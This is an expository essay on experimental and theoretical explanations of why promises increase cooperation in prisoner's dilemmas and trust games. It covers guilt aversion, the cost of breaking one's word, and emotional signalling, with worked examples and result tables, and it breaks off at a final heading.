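*Simple guilt and cooperation* (Peeters and Vorsatz, 2018) proves this pattern for prisoner's dilemmas in general. Mutual defection is an equilibrium however strongly players feel guilt. Once guilt passes a threshold, there is also an equilibrium in which both players cooperate and another in which they randomise. In the randomising equilibrium, Ann and Ben would each cooperate half the time if θ = 1.

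A promise can move the players from the second outcome to the first. Suppose θ is 1 and, without talk, Ann thinks Ben gives her a 30% chance of cooperating. Defecting would gain her 4 and cause her 2.4 in guilt, so she defects. If she promises to cooperate and thinks this has raised his estimate to 80%, the guilt from defecting rises to 6.4, so she cooperates. Ben was right to believe her, as she expected him to. If Ben makes the same promise and Ann believes him, he has the same reason to keep it.

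But if Ben treats the promise as uninformative and Ann knows it, *q* stays low and she defects, which confirms his doubts. Battigalli and Dufwenberg say in their survey that guilt aversion is consistent with communication helping but does not imply that it will. To predict that promises increase cooperation, the theory must also assume that listeners tend to take promises at face value.

Guilt aversion can explain why promises work on some people and fail on others. In the example above, raising *q* from 0.3 to 0.8 lowers the sensitivity a player needs to cooperate from about 1.67 to 0.63. Players between these values cooperate because of the promise. Those below 0.63 break it, and those above 1.67 would have cooperated anyway. Guilt aversion can also explain why some lies bother nobody. Charness and Dufwenberg give the example of poker, where players expect each other to mislead, so a bluff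 disappoints no one.

The guilt explanation applies less obviously to people who only receive a promise, like the receivers who cooperated in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment. Under the simple formula, Ben's guilt depends on what Ann expects of him, and her promise concerns only her own choice. Her promise would make him feel guiltier about defecting only if he inferred that someone who promises cooperation probably expects it in return.

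### A trust game with a hidden choice

Charness and Dufwenberg ran their experiment at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 15 sessions of 24 to 36 people. Each person played once, with an anonymous partner in the same classroom. The first player chose between In and Out, and Out paid both players $5. If the first player chose In, the second player could either keep $14 and leave the first player with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling paid the second player $10. It paid the first player $12 unless the die came up 1, in which case the first player got nothing, so the first player's average payoff from a roll was $10.

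Because of the die, a first player who received nothing could not tell whether the second player had kept the money or rolled a 1. The experimenters never revealed which had happened. To keep the choice hidden, they rolled a die for every second player, including those who had chosen not to roll.

If the first player expects the second to roll with probability *q*, keeping the money disappoints the first player by $10*q* and earns the second player an extra $4. A second player with guilt sensitivity θ should roll when θ*q* is more than 0.4. Second players should be more likely to roll the higher they estimate *q* to be.

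In some sessions, second players could first write anything they liked on a sheet of paper for their partner, and in others first players could do so. Two further versions raised the payment for Out to $7 each, which made relying on a partner less attractive to first players. Second players chose without knowing whether their partner had chosen In, so the experimenters observed a decision from all of them.

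After everyone had chosen, the experimenters asked first players to guess what proportion of second players had rolled. They asked second players to guess the average answer of the first players who had chosen In, and used this guess to measure *q*. A guess within five percentage points of the correct figure earned $5.

| Payment for Out | Who could write | First players choosing In | Second players rolling | Pairs doing both | Average guess of second players who rolled / did not |
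|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Nobody | 56% | 44% | 20% | 54 / 40 |
| $5 | Second player | 74% | 67% | 50% | 73 / 45 |
| $5 | First player | 67% | 39% | 26% | 70 / 50 |
| $7 | Nobody | 23% | 25% | 8% | 69 / 42 |
| $7 | Second player | 47% | 49% | 31% | 67 / 37 |

Messages from second players raised both trust and trustworthiness. The share of pairs who chose In and Roll rose from 20% to 50% when Out paid $5, and from 8% to 31% when Out paid $7. Messages from first players had no significant effect.

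Most of the difference came from promises. Charness and Dufwenberg sorted the messages into promises, empty talk and blank sheets, and counted any statement of intent as a promise. Of the 48 second players who promised to roll, 38 (79%) did, compared with 14 of the 43 (33%) who did not promise. First players chose In after 79% of promises and in 37% of the other cases. Some promises were lies, such as that of a second player who wrote "You have my word" and then kept the $14.

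In all five versions, second players who rolled gave higher estimates of what first players expected of them than those who kept the money did. The gaps ran from about 15 to 30 percentage points, and all were statistically significant. Guilt aversion predicts this pattern, while a selfish player's choice would not depend on the partner's expectations.

### Does the belief or the promise do the work?

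Beliefs differed much less than behaviour did. Second players who promised guessed 63% on average, and those who did not guessed 55%. In Charness and Dufwenberg's regression, which used two of the five versions, a rise of this size would lift a 33% rate of rolling to about 42%, but 79% of those who promised rolled. This comparison is probably unfair to the guilt explanation, because second players guessed the average expectation of all first players who chose In. A second player who had written a moving promise might have thought that its reader trusted them far more than the average first player did.

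The sessions in which first players wrote the messages are a second difficulty for the guilt explanation. From the figures in the table, second players in those sessions guessed 58% on average, compared with 46% when nobody could write, so they believed that more was expected of them. Yet 39% of them rolled, compared with 44% when nobody could write. With about 45 second players in each group, this decrease could be chance, but guilt aversion predicts an increase.

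Charness and Dufwenberg also considered whether people might simply dislike lying, and used the same regression to argue against this. They compared second players who could write messages with those who could only receive them, controlling for their guesses. Neither of the two terms for the difference between the groups was statistically significant, but together the estimates are not small. At a guess of 60%, they imply that a player with a 50% chance of rolling in the first group would have had a 29% chance in the second. So the regression doesn't rule out that people dislike breaking their word.

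The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. People often assume that others would choose as they do, a tendency called the false consensus effect. A second player who decided to roll for a reason other than guilt might therefore think that most second players would roll, and that first players would expect this. The choice would then explain the belief, rather than the reverse. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledged that their design could not rule this out. In 2008, Christoph Vanberg challenged the guilt explanation with an experiment that separated promises from expectations.

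The version with a $7 payment shows that second players were far from reasoning carefully about expectations. If only money matters, a first player who gives up a sure $5 must think the second player at least 50% likely to roll, and one who gives up $7 must think it at least 70% likely. A second player who worked this out would know that anyone choosing In expects more of them when Out pays $7, and should feel more guilt about keeping the money. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey describes this reasoning for a similar game with a $5 payment, where it implies that a guilt sensitivity above 0.8 is enough for sharing. With $7, the threshold would fall to 0.57. But second players rolled less often when Out paid $7, whether or not there were messages, and their average guess without messages was slightly lower.

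### Guilt after a prisoner's dilemma

Peeters and Vorsatz tested the link between beliefs and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma itself, using three sets of payoffs. Players who thought their partner expected them to cooperate were more likely to do so, as guilt aversion predicts. They also tended to think that their partner would cooperate, and players with this belief were more likely to cooperate too. Because the two beliefs were highly correlated, the pattern fits both people who don't want to disappoint a partner and people who cooperate when they think the other will.

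In *Communication and Guilt in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Miettinen and Suetens (2008) asked people directly how guilty they felt. In Jena, Germany, 140 students played an anonymous prisoner's dilemma once. If both players cooperated, each earned 10 euros, and if both defected, each earned 6. If only one defected, the defector earned 16 and the cooperator 4. Before choosing, each player could tell the other that they wanted both of them to cooperate, or say nothing. This message is weaker than a promise, because a player can sincerely want both to cooperate and then defect. Miettinen and Suetens defined a mutual agreement as both players sending the message.

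Among players with a mutual agreement, 59% cooperated, compared with 26% of the others. Part of this gap may exist because cooperative people were more willing to send the message. Guilt aversion depends on what a player believes the other player expects. Players who sent the message were 26 percentage points more likely to believe that the other player expected them to cooperate, though this result was only marginally significant. Players who received the message were 55 points more likely to expect the other player to cooperate.

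Players rated their guilt from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very intensely), first after choosing and again after learning what the other player had done. They also rated other emotions, so that the purpose of the study would not be obvious. The table gives the median ratings.

| Player's own choice | Agreement | Before learning the other's choice | After learning that the other defected | After learning that the other cooperated |
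|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defected | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Defected | Yes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cooperated | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperated | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Defectors felt guilty mainly when the other player had cooperated, and more so if the two had agreed to cooperate. Learning that the other player had also defected significantly reduced their guilt. Some of the median guilt levels come from small groups, since only 8 players defected alone without an agreement and 22 did so with one.

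The ratings come from players who defected despite any guilt they expected to feel. Someone sensitive enough to guilt cooperates and so never feels it, which is why Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey describes guilt as an emotion that can affect an outcome without occurring. Miettinen and Suetens were aware that players who expected to feel guilty might have chosen differently because of it, so they looked separately at 15 defectors who had expected the other player to defect but then learned that the other player had cooperated. These defectors had little reason to anticipate guilt when they chose, but they too felt guiltier if there had been an agreement.

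In three of the four versions of the experiment, a lone defector had to pay the other player a small fine, which was 20 cents in two versions and 1 euro in the third. The fine did not significantly change the rate of cooperation, but lone defectors who paid it felt less guilty. The simple formula predicts some reduction in guilt because the fine compensates the other player, but 20 cents only lowers a possible disappointment of 6 euros to 5.80. The fine may have reduced guilt by making defection feel like something the player had paid for. Among the 15 surprised defectors, the fine's effect on guilt was no longer statistically significant.

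### Guilt towards someone who also defected

The drop in guilt after learning that the other player had defected is a problem for the simple formula. Suppose Ben defects while expecting Ann to cooperate with probability *q*. His expected payoff is 12*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 8*q*. If Ann defects, he earns 4, so his disappointment is 8*q*, the same as if he had cooperated. Under the formula, Ann should feel as guilty about disappointing a man who hoped to exploit her as about betraying one who trusted her.

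The guilt explanation also allows an equilibrium in which Ann cooperates, Ben defects and both expect this, though few people would call Ann's motive guilt. If θ is 0.5 or more, Ann accepts 0 dollars because defecting would leave Ben with 4 when he had counted on 12.

With the payoffs in Jena, the formula makes the even stranger prediction that players feel more guilt towards a defector than towards a cooperator. A defector who expected cooperation hoped for 16 euros and received 6, a disappointment of 10. A cooperator who expected cooperation hoped for 10 euros and received 4, a disappointment of 6.

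The simple formula can explain only part of the drop. On learning that Ben defected, Ann may conclude that he never expected her to cooperate, so she has not let him down. But from the cooperation rates that Miettinen and Suetens report, about 19 of the 42 people who defected after an agreement had expected the other player to cooperate and thought that the other expected the same of them. If we treat these yes-or-no guesses as certain, the average defector after an agreement got at least 4.50 euros less than expected, compared with at most 6 euros less for a cooperator. Players who judged each other correctly should therefore have felt at least three quarters as much guilt towards defectors as towards cooperators, but their median guilt rating was 0 towards defectors and 2 towards cooperators.

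Battigalli and Dufwenberg acknowledge a related weakness in their survey. The formula counts unreasonable expectations as much as reasonable ones. The traveller might well enjoy giving nothing to a taxi driver who expected all the money in her wallet, even though he would be very disappointed. Similarly, Ben may have no claim on Ann's cooperation if he did not intend to cooperate himself.

Other models tie guilt to agreements or norms. In López-Pérez's model, from *Aversion to norm-breaking* (2008), people dislike violating a norm. Miettinen and Suetens cite this model for the assumption that breaking a norm of cooperation causes guilt only if others keep to it. In *Promises and conventions* (2013), Miettinen assumes that people feel guilty about breaching an agreement, and guiltier the more harm the breach does. He finds that beneficial agreements are easier to sustain when one player's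 cooperation makes cooperating more attractive to the other.

The smallest change to the simple formula is to count Ben's disappointment only if he cooperated. Let *p* be the probability, in Ann's view, that Ben cooperates, and let *q* now be how strongly she thinks he expects her to cooperate if he does. Defecting still gains her 4 dollars, but her expected guilt is 8θ*qp* instead of 8θ*q*, so she cooperates when θ*qp* is at least 0.5. With θ = 1 and *q* = 0.8, she cooperates if she thinks Ben is 80% likely to cooperate, but not if she thinks he is 50% likely to.

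Under the revised formula, a promise affects both the sender and the receiver. Ann's promise raises *q* and Ben's raises *p*, so receivers now have a reason to respond to a promise. The equilibrium in which Ann lets Ben exploit her disappears, because she feels no guilt towards someone she knows will defect. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

If Ben fully believes Ann and θ = 0.75, the revised formula makes being the lone defector worth 12 − 6 = 6 to her, while mutual defection is worth 4. Their prisoner's dilemma then becomes the stag hunt in which she wants to cooperate if Ben is at least two thirds likely to do so. This makes her promise self-committing, although she would still want Ben to believe her if she planned to defect. With θ = 1.25, lone defection is worth only 2 to her, less than mutual defection, so the promise is also self-signalling.

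The revised formula also helps explain why ready-made messages had so much less effect in Charness's Barcelona experiment than in Duffy and Feltovich's Pittsburgh one. In Barcelona, receivers cooperated after about 8% of cooperative messages. A sender who knew this would expect defecting to gain about 57 points on average and cause at most about 7 points of disappointment. Guilt would stop only a sender who minded the partner's disappointment more than eight times as much as losing the same amount of money. In Pittsburgh, where receivers cooperated after half of the cooperative messages, defecting gained a sender 20 points on average and caused up to 30 points of disappointment, so guilt could stop a sender who minded the disappointment only about 0.67 times as much as losing the same amount. But neither experiment measured beliefs, and the formula does not explain why receivers in Barcelona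 cooperated so rarely.

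## The word-keeping explanation: a personal cost of breaking a promise

Many people dislike breaking a promise, whatever the other person expects. Under the word-keeping explanation, Ann bears a personal cost if she promises to cooperate and then defects, even if Ben never believed her. If she made no promise, she bears no such cost for defecting, even if Ben was counting on her. The guilt formula gives the opposite result in both cases, because it depends only on how far Ben's earnings fall short of what he expected.

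The evidence for guilt does not rule out this explanation. Vanberg (2008) points out in *Why do people keep their promises* that the second players in Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game who thought their partners expected more of them may have differed from the others in altruism or some other respect.

### A cost that only the promiser knows

Cooperation is easy to predict if Ann and Ben both know that breaking a promise feels as bad to each of them as losing 5 dollars, but strangers do not know this about each other. *Communication and cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Bahel, Ball and Sarangi, 2022) models this uncertainty. Two players can exchange messages that amount to "I will cooperate if you do". If a player sends such a message and then deceives the other, the model subtracts an amount from the deceiver's payoff, and only that player knows the amount.

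The model uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which players do as well as they can given their beliefs, which are based on the messages and the known distribution of costs. Such a game can have several equilibria, but Bahel and colleagues prove that exactly one symmetric equilibrium, in which both players follow the same plan, produces the most cooperation. In that equilibrium, players cooperate less often when they gain more from lying or lose more from being deceived.

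A simplified version shows why. Suppose that Ann and Ben have both promised, "I will cooperate if you do," and that each player's cost of breaking the promise is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 25 dollars. A player bears this cost only after defecting against a partner who cooperated, since that is the only way to break the promise.

Let *p* be the probability that Ben cooperates, and *c* Ann's cost. Defecting earns her 4 more dollars, as always, and costs her *cp* on average. She therefore cooperates if *cp* is at least 4, or *c* is at least 4/*p*. The share of people with a cost that high is 1 − 4/(25*p*). Ben reasons in the same way, so in equilibrium this share must equal *p*:

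*p* = 1 − 4/(25*p*), which gives *p*² − *p* + 0.16 = 0

The solutions are cooperation rates of 20% and 80%. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody cooperates, because a player who expects the other to defect can break the promise without deceiving a cooperator.

The 20% equilibrium is a tipping point. If players expected 25% of others to cooperate, anyone with a cost of at least 16 would keep their promise, which is 36% of people. If they expected 36%, then 56% would keep it, and the rate would climb until it reached 80%. If they expected only 15%, only players with a cost of nearly 27 or more would keep it, and nobody has a cost that high, so cooperation would collapse. At the 20% equilibrium, players who keep their promise earn 1.60 on average, less than the 4 each they would earn by making no promise. At the 80% equilibrium, they earn 6.40.

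### Why trust matters for one kind of promise

Now suppose that players bear the cost whenever they break the promise, even if the partner also defects. This fits an unconditional promise such as "I will cooperate", which Ann breaks whenever she defects. Defecting still gains her 4 but costs her the full *c*, whatever Ben does. She cooperates if her *c* is at least 4, which is true of 21 people in 25, so in the only equilibrium 84% of players cooperate.

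Trust matters for the conditional promise because Ann's expected cost shrinks as she becomes more doubtful about Ben, while her gain from defecting stays at 4. If she is certain that he will cooperate, a cost of 4 is enough to keep her honest. If she thinks the odds are even, she needs a cost of 8. With the unconditional promise, neither the gain nor the cost depends on Ben, so she can ignore what he will do. (In a prisoner's dilemma where the gain from defecting varies with the other's choice, her beliefs would matter a little, but only through the money.)

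Let *g* be what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and *l* what a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. Both are 4 in Ann and Ben's game. Ann cooperates if her cost of breaking the promise is at least *g* + *l*(1 − *p*)/*p* when the promise is conditional, or at least *gp* + *l*(1 − *p*) when it is unconditional. The table gives the highest equilibrium rate of cooperation for each type of promise.

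| Lone defector earns | Lone cooperator earns | Conditional promise | Unconditional promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 80% | 84% |
| 14 | 0 | 69% | 78% |
| 16 | 0 | 55% | 72% |
| 18 | 0 | 0% | 68% |
| 12 | −2 | 77% | 83% |
| 12 | −4 | 71% | 81% |
| 12 | −6 | 0% | 79% |

Under a conditional promise, a change in the payoffs affects cooperation directly, and then again as players adjust their expectations. If the lone defector's payoff rises from 12 to 14 and players still expect 80% cooperation, the cost needed to keep a player honest rises from 5 to 7, and 72% cooperate. Players who expect only 72% need a still higher cost to stay honest, so cooperation falls further and settles at 69%. At a payoff of 18, it keeps falling until it reaches zero.

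Bahel and colleagues also find that cooperation may decrease as a population starts to value honesty more. In the simplified version, this can't happen if everyone's cost rises, but it can if only the average does. Suppose 30% of people feel no cost and the rest feel a cost of 25. The average cost rises from 12.50 to 17.50, yet at most 70% cooperate instead of 80%. Cooperation depends on how many people have a cost above the threshold, so a few very scrupulous people cannot make up for many who feel no cost.

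The two kinds of promise also lead to different predictions for the ready-made messages in Barcelona and Pittsburgh. If breaking the announcement cost senders something whatever the receiver did, a cost of about 38 cents would have been enough to make a sender keep their word in Barcelona, and 20 cents in Pittsburgh. If it cost them something only when the receiver cooperated, the cost would have had to be about $4.50 in Barcelona and 40 cents in Pittsburgh. These figures assume that senders correctly judged how often receivers would cooperate after a cooperative message. Both versions predict that more senders would keep their word in Pittsburgh, as they did, but the second predicts a much larger gap.

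Neither version explains cooperation by receivers in those experiments, because the receivers had promised nothing. Some other motive, such as a wish to repay cooperation, is needed to explain it.

### A cost that grows with the harm

In the model by Bahel and colleagues, the size of the cost depends only on the person. In Miettinen's model, it also depends on the situation. Miettinen calls the cost guilt in his 2013 article, but Ann feels it for breaching an agreement, and Ben's expectations matter only because both players know from the agreement what to expect. They need not reach the agreement by talking, since a convention that both players know works in the same way.

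In an early version of the article, guilt grows with both the harm and how much the agreement offered the person who breaks it. There is no guilt if the players never reached an agreement or if the other player also breaches. Miettinen (2008), in *Contracts and Promises*, defends the second exception on the grounds that people do not usually feel bad about protecting themselves from exploitation.

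In one of Miettinen's examples, guilt is a player's sensitivity multiplied by two amounts: what the agreement would earn that player above mutual defection, and the harm a breach would do to the other player. For Ann these amounts are 4 and 8, so her guilt is 32 times her sensitivity. Defecting gains her 4, so she keeps the agreement if her sensitivity is at least 1/8. An agreement that pays both players more is easier to keep, even if the gain from defecting is the same. If mutual cooperation paid 10 and lone defection 14, defecting would still gain Ann 4, but the agreement would earn her 6 above mutual defection and a breach would cost Ben 10, so a sensitivity of 1/15 would be enough.

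If both players are sensitive enough, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game like the stag hunt. Miettinen assumes that the players know each other's sensitivity, so they will keep any agreement they can keep. In the model by Bahel and colleagues, by contrast, Ann can never rule out that Ben is one of the 20% who will cheat her.

Miettinen's direct evidence that the cost of breaking a promise grows with the harm comes from experiments on lying. Gneezy (2005) found that people weigh their gain from a lie against the harm to the other person, and that more of them refuse to lie when the harm is greater. Miettinen also draws support from public goods games. Suppose that each dollar in a common fund returns 75 cents to each of two players. Withholding a promised dollar then gains a player 25 cents and costs the partner 75 cents, however much both have already put in. If returns diminish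 instead, the first dollar might return 90 cents to each player and the last only 55. Withholding the first dollar would then gain a player 10 cents and cost the partner 90, while withholding the last would gain 45 and cost the partner 55. As the promised contributions get larger, the temptation to break the agreement rises and the harm from breaking it falls, so the most efficient agreements are the hardest to keep.

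Two experiments on groups that could communicate fit this pattern. Contributions were close to the efficient level in Isaac and Walker (1988), which used constant returns, and well below it in Isaac, McCue and Plott (1985), which used diminishing returns. According to Miettinen, a fixed cost of breaking one's word would not produce this difference. Isaac and Walker's simpler explanation is that groups find it harder to identify the best contribution when it lies between nothing and everything. Players in both experiments also met repeatedly, so their behaviour may reflect the prospect of later rounds as well as a dislike of breaking promises.

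### Keeping a promise or caring about the group

Psychologists arrived at the word-keeping explanation from a different dispute, about why discussion raises cooperation. According to the group identity explanation, discussion might do so by making people feel like members of a group and care about its welfare. Several experiments tested this explanation against commitment, and *The Group Discussion Effect* (Meleady, Hopthrow and Crisp, 2013) reviews them.

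Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes (1988) let people discuss whether to keep a sum of money or give it up to benefit the other members of their group. After the discussion, the experimenters announced that the money would go to members of a different group. Of those who had taken part in a discussion, 59% still gave the money up, compared with 30% in the control condition. Loyalty to the people they had talked to does not obviously explain this, because giving no longer helped them. Someone who had said "I will give" might still have felt bound, but could also have considered the promise void because it was about giving to their own group. The discussion may instead have reminded people of a general duty to be generous. Orbell and his colleagues thought that group identity, not agreement within the group, directly caused cooperation.

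Braver and Wilson (1986) gave groups of nine a problem in which three members had to give up their money so that the others could earn a bonus. Every group held a lottery to pick the three. The choices were anonymous, yet 71% of those who lost the lottery gave up their money. The lottery gave them no reason to care more about the group than the winners did.

*Communication, Commitment, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland, 1994) is the most direct test. It varied how much a single contribution improved the group's chance of success. If people contribute because they care about the group, discussion should raise contributions most when contributing does the most good, whereas people who contribute because they said they would should do so even when it hardly helps. Discussion raised cooperation by about the same amount whether or not contributions were effective,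 and Meleady and colleagues report that cooperation was still 30% higher with discussion when a contribution made little difference. Members' own ratings of group identity explained some of the variation in cooperation, but discussion still had an effect after controlling for these ratings.

This result supports a preference for keeping one's word, but it is hard to reconcile with Miettinen's version, in which the cost of breaking a promise grows with the harm done. If so, people should break promises more readily when contributions do little, and discussion should have less effect. A fixed cost fits the finding better, but Gneezy's experiments on lying and the public goods experiments with diminishing returns suggest that the cost does grow with the harm. One experiment that finds no difference is weak evidence that none exists, so the size of the cost remains unsettled.

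Bouas and Komorita (1996) separated the two explanations by giving some groups a sense of common fate and then letting them discuss either the dilemma or something else. Members identified equally strongly with their group in both cases but cooperated more after discussing the dilemma, so group identity alone does not explain the increase in cooperation.

Kerr and three colleagues (1997) tested whether fear of exposure makes people keep the promises they make in such discussions. The experimenters told every group that they would videotape its discussion, then left the room. They returned to some groups with a ruined cassette, said the recorder had failed, and assured everyone that nobody would ever learn who had contributed. Members of the other groups expected the experimenters to reveal their choices to the group. Cooperation was equally high in both conditions. This is the best evidence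 so far against the view that people keep such promises only because breaking them would look bad.

Other findings suggest that commitment explains only part of the effect of discussion. *Encouraging cooperation*, a later study of the prisoner's dilemma, reports that feelings of solidarity have only a weak effect, but that discussing an unrelated task raised cooperation when the task required coordination and had real consequences. The players had made no promise about the dilemma, so a dislike of breaking promises can't explain the increase. The study attributes it to cooperative norms that the discussion brought to mind. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, also favors norms over group identity as the explanation for communication's effect. On that view, promise-keeping is one of several norms that discussion can bring to mind.

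### Promises and threats in a bargaining game

If people keep their word because they dislike being inconsistent, promises should also work outside social dilemmas. Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), in *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, tested this with business and economics students in Stockholm, who played once with an anonymous partner in another room. A seller could invest 60 Swedish kronor, about 8 dollars, to create 100 kronor. The buyer then proposed how to divide the 100. If the seller rejected the proposal, both got nothing and the seller lost the 60. If everyone were selfish, sellers would accept any positive offer, so buyers would offer almost nothing and no seller would invest.

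| Who could send a message | Pairs | Sellers who invested | Average offer to the seller | Average profit of investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 35% | 49 | −13 |
| Buyer | 30 | 53% | 70 | 9 |
| Seller | 33 | 64% | 63 | −6 |

Of the 16 sellers who invested after a buyer's message, 10 had received an explicit promise of 70 or 80 kronor, and all 10 buyers kept their promises. Threats were much less reliable. Nine sellers threatened to reject any offer below a certain amount. Five of them received lower offers anyway, and four accepted.

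The increase in investment from 35% to 53% could easily be chance, but the increase in offers from 49 to 70 probably was not. Buyers made seven other promises to sellers who did not invest, so nobody knows whether the buyers would have kept them. Guilt aversion would also lead buyers to keep promises here, because a seller who invests after a promise of 80 presumably expects 80.

Ellingsen and Johannesson explain why promises held and threats did not by combining a dislike of lying with a dislike of unequal earnings. Suppose a buyer minds each krona by which she is ahead of the seller as much as losing a quarter of a krona. Raising her offer by one krona costs her that krona but closes the gap by two, so her net loss is equivalent to only half a krona. If lying feels as bad to her as losing 10 kronor, she can credibly promise 20 kronor more than she would otherwise have offered. Her dislike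 of inequality therefore lets a small dislike of lying support a larger promise. A dislike of inequality weakens the seller's threat to reject an offer, because carrying it out would leave the seller 60 kronor behind.

From the difference in offers, Ellingsen and Johannesson estimate the cost of lying at 24 kronor, or about 3 dollars, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 44. A cost of 24 kronor would not keep a selfish buyer honest. They calculate that a selfish buyer facing sellers with a realistic mix of attitudes to unfairness would honour a promise of 80 kronor only if lying cost at least 40. The ten kept promises therefore suggest that buyers cared about fairness as well as their word, or that those who made promises disliked lying more than average. Ellingsen and Johannesson leave open whether the cost is fixed or grows with the stakes.

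### A promise after three weeks

In most of these experiments, players choose within minutes of making a promise. They may keep it only because the exchange is fresh, and might feel little discomfort about breaking it later. Ederer and Schneider (2018), in *The Persistent Power of Promises*, tested this with 707 students in Zurich and at Yale, using Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game with larger payoffs. If the first player stayed out, both players earned $15. Otherwise, the second player could keep the money and earn $42, or roll a die and earn $30, which gave the first player a five-in-six chance of $36.

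Some second players decided during the session, others online within a day of leaving the laboratory, and others online in a one-day window three weeks later. Each made ten choices, and the computer picked one at random. Participants received most of their money only after completing the online part, so few dropped out. Of the second players who had to decide three weeks later, 3.3% did not respond.

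Without messages, second players chose to roll between 35% and 38% of the time, depending on when they decided. With messages from second players, they rolled between 55% and 58% of the time. The delay made no significant difference in either case, and second players were no more likely to make promises when they knew they would decide later. First players trusted them about as much with a delay as without one.

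Second players who made an explicit promise rolled in an average of 6.3 of their ten choices across the three timings, compared with 4.7 for those who wrote something else and 3.7 for those who could not write a message. Someone who had written "I will choose Roll" could have literally kept the promise by rolling in only a few of the ten. Most promisers did not do this, since 78% of them made the same choice all ten times.

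Most second players also remembered their promises without being reminded. When Ederer and Schneider asked them to reproduce their messages after choosing, 86% of those who had promised remembered doing so, and 80% did after three weeks. Of those who had only written that rolling would be best for both players, 29% later remembered having made a promise. Some people may therefore feel bound by words that do not strictly commit them to anything. This would help explain why players who made no explicit promise still rolled somewhat more often than those who could not write, though that difference was only marginally significant.

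A passing mood or the pressure of the moment would be unlikely to last three weeks, so these results favour a more durable motive, but they do not show that the motive is keeping one's word. Second players who could send messages also thought their partners expected more of them. The difference was about 1.4 choices out of ten when they decided at once, and it did not clearly fade with the delay. A player who dislikes disappointing others would therefore have had the same reason to roll after three weeks as on the first day.

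## The emotional signalling explanation: showing that one can be trusted

The economist Robert Frank argued that other people can sometimes detect a bad conscience, which the guilt and word-keeping explanations treat as a private burden on the person who breaks a promise. If lying makes Ann blush or stumble over her words, Ben learns something from seeing and hearing her promise that he couldn't learn from the words alone. On this view, talk raises cooperation because it lets trustworthy people recognise each other, and what Ann says matters less than how she looks and sounds when she says it.

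Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, noted that a blush may embarrass a liar but that there can be "great advantage in being known to be a blusher" when people need to trust each other. He developed the idea in his 1988 book *Passions within Reason*.

### Emotions as commitments

Frank started from what he called the commitment problem, which Prospect magazine illustrates with a story by the economist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises not to, but both know that he will have no reason to keep his promise once he is free, so the kidnapper can't safely let him go. The victim would be better off if he could bind himself to his promise.

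Frank thought that emotions can make commitments binding. As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt restrains people when calculation favours cheating, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when they lose more by punishing than they gain. But a conscience that nobody can see does not help its owner in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If Ben can't tell whether Ann is honest, her honesty doesn't affect his choice, and she gives up the 4 dollars she would have gained by defecting. She benefits from her honesty only if other cooperators can see it and so choose to cooperate with her.

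Emotional signalling would explain some of the experimental findings. A promise chosen from a list of prewritten messages should have little effect on cooperation, because it gives no sign of what its sender feels. People who receive a promise without making one should respond to it if it helps them judge the sender. Emotional signalling would also explain why liars exist, since detecting them takes effort.

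### Why honest people and cheats could coexist

Suppose a population contains cooperators and defectors who look alike at first glance. A cooperator who spends 1 dollar's worth of effort examining them can tell them apart and choose another cooperator as a partner. The two cooperators earn 8 dollars each, or 7 after subtracting that effort, while defectors are left to play each other and earn 4 dollars each.

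A cooperator could save the dollar by playing with whoever comes along. If a share *h* of the population are cooperators, she then earns 8*h* on average. Paying for scrutiny leaves her with 7, so it is worthwhile as long as *h* is less than seven eighths.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator who checks | Cooperator who doesn't check | Defector, if cooperators check | Defector, if cooperators don't check |
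|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 75% | 7 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 87.5% | 7 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| 95% | 7 | 7.60 | 4 | 11.60 |

Once cooperators make up more than seven eighths of the population, they do better by not checking their partners. Defectors can then exploit them and earn 4 more than they do. If people with higher earnings have more children or more imitators, the defectors multiply until the share of cooperators drops below seven eighths. Checking is then worthwhile again, so the defectors' earnings fall back to 4 and the cooperators multiply. The population therefore stays close to seven eighths cooperators, and neither type takes over.

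The mixture of cooperators and defectors depends on the cost of scrutiny. At a cost of 2, cooperators stop checking when they make up three quarters of the population. If scrutiny were free, they would always check and the defectors would die out. If it cost 4 or more, cooperators who checked would earn no more than defectors.

The example assumes that people can choose their partners, which laboratory players usually can't. Suppose instead that a cooperator pays 1 to inspect an assigned partner and defects if the partner is a defector. She earns 7 with a cooperator and 3 with a defector, or 3 + 4*h* on average, where *h* is the share of cooperators in the population. This is more than the defectors' 4 only if *h* is above one quarter. Checking earns more than blind trust until *h* reaches three quarters. A stable mixture is therefore still possible, but a few cooperators in a population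 of defectors would earn less than the defectors and could not spread.

Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman (2010) formalised this kind of argument in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk*. Each player chooses a strategy, and conversation then reveals it to the other player with probability *p*. A "nice" player cooperates after learning that the other is also nice, and defects otherwise. With Ann and Ben's payoffs, two nice players earn 4 + 4*p* each on average. A player who switched to defection would earn only 4, because nice players cooperate only when they learn that the other is nice. Both playing nice is therefore an equilibrium however small *p* is, although they will rarely cooperate when *p* is small.

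A more trusting player would cooperate unless she caught the other planning to cheat. Two such players always cooperate and earn 8 each. A player who planned to cheat would go unnoticed with probability 1 − *p* and earn 12 − 8*p* on average, which is no more than 8 when *p* is at least one half.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that conversation never gives a false impression and that players can't change their strategy after reading their partner. Without the second assumption, Ann could learn that Ben is nice and then defect. In Frank's theory, her emotions stop her from taking advantage of him.

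### Can people predict a partner's choice?

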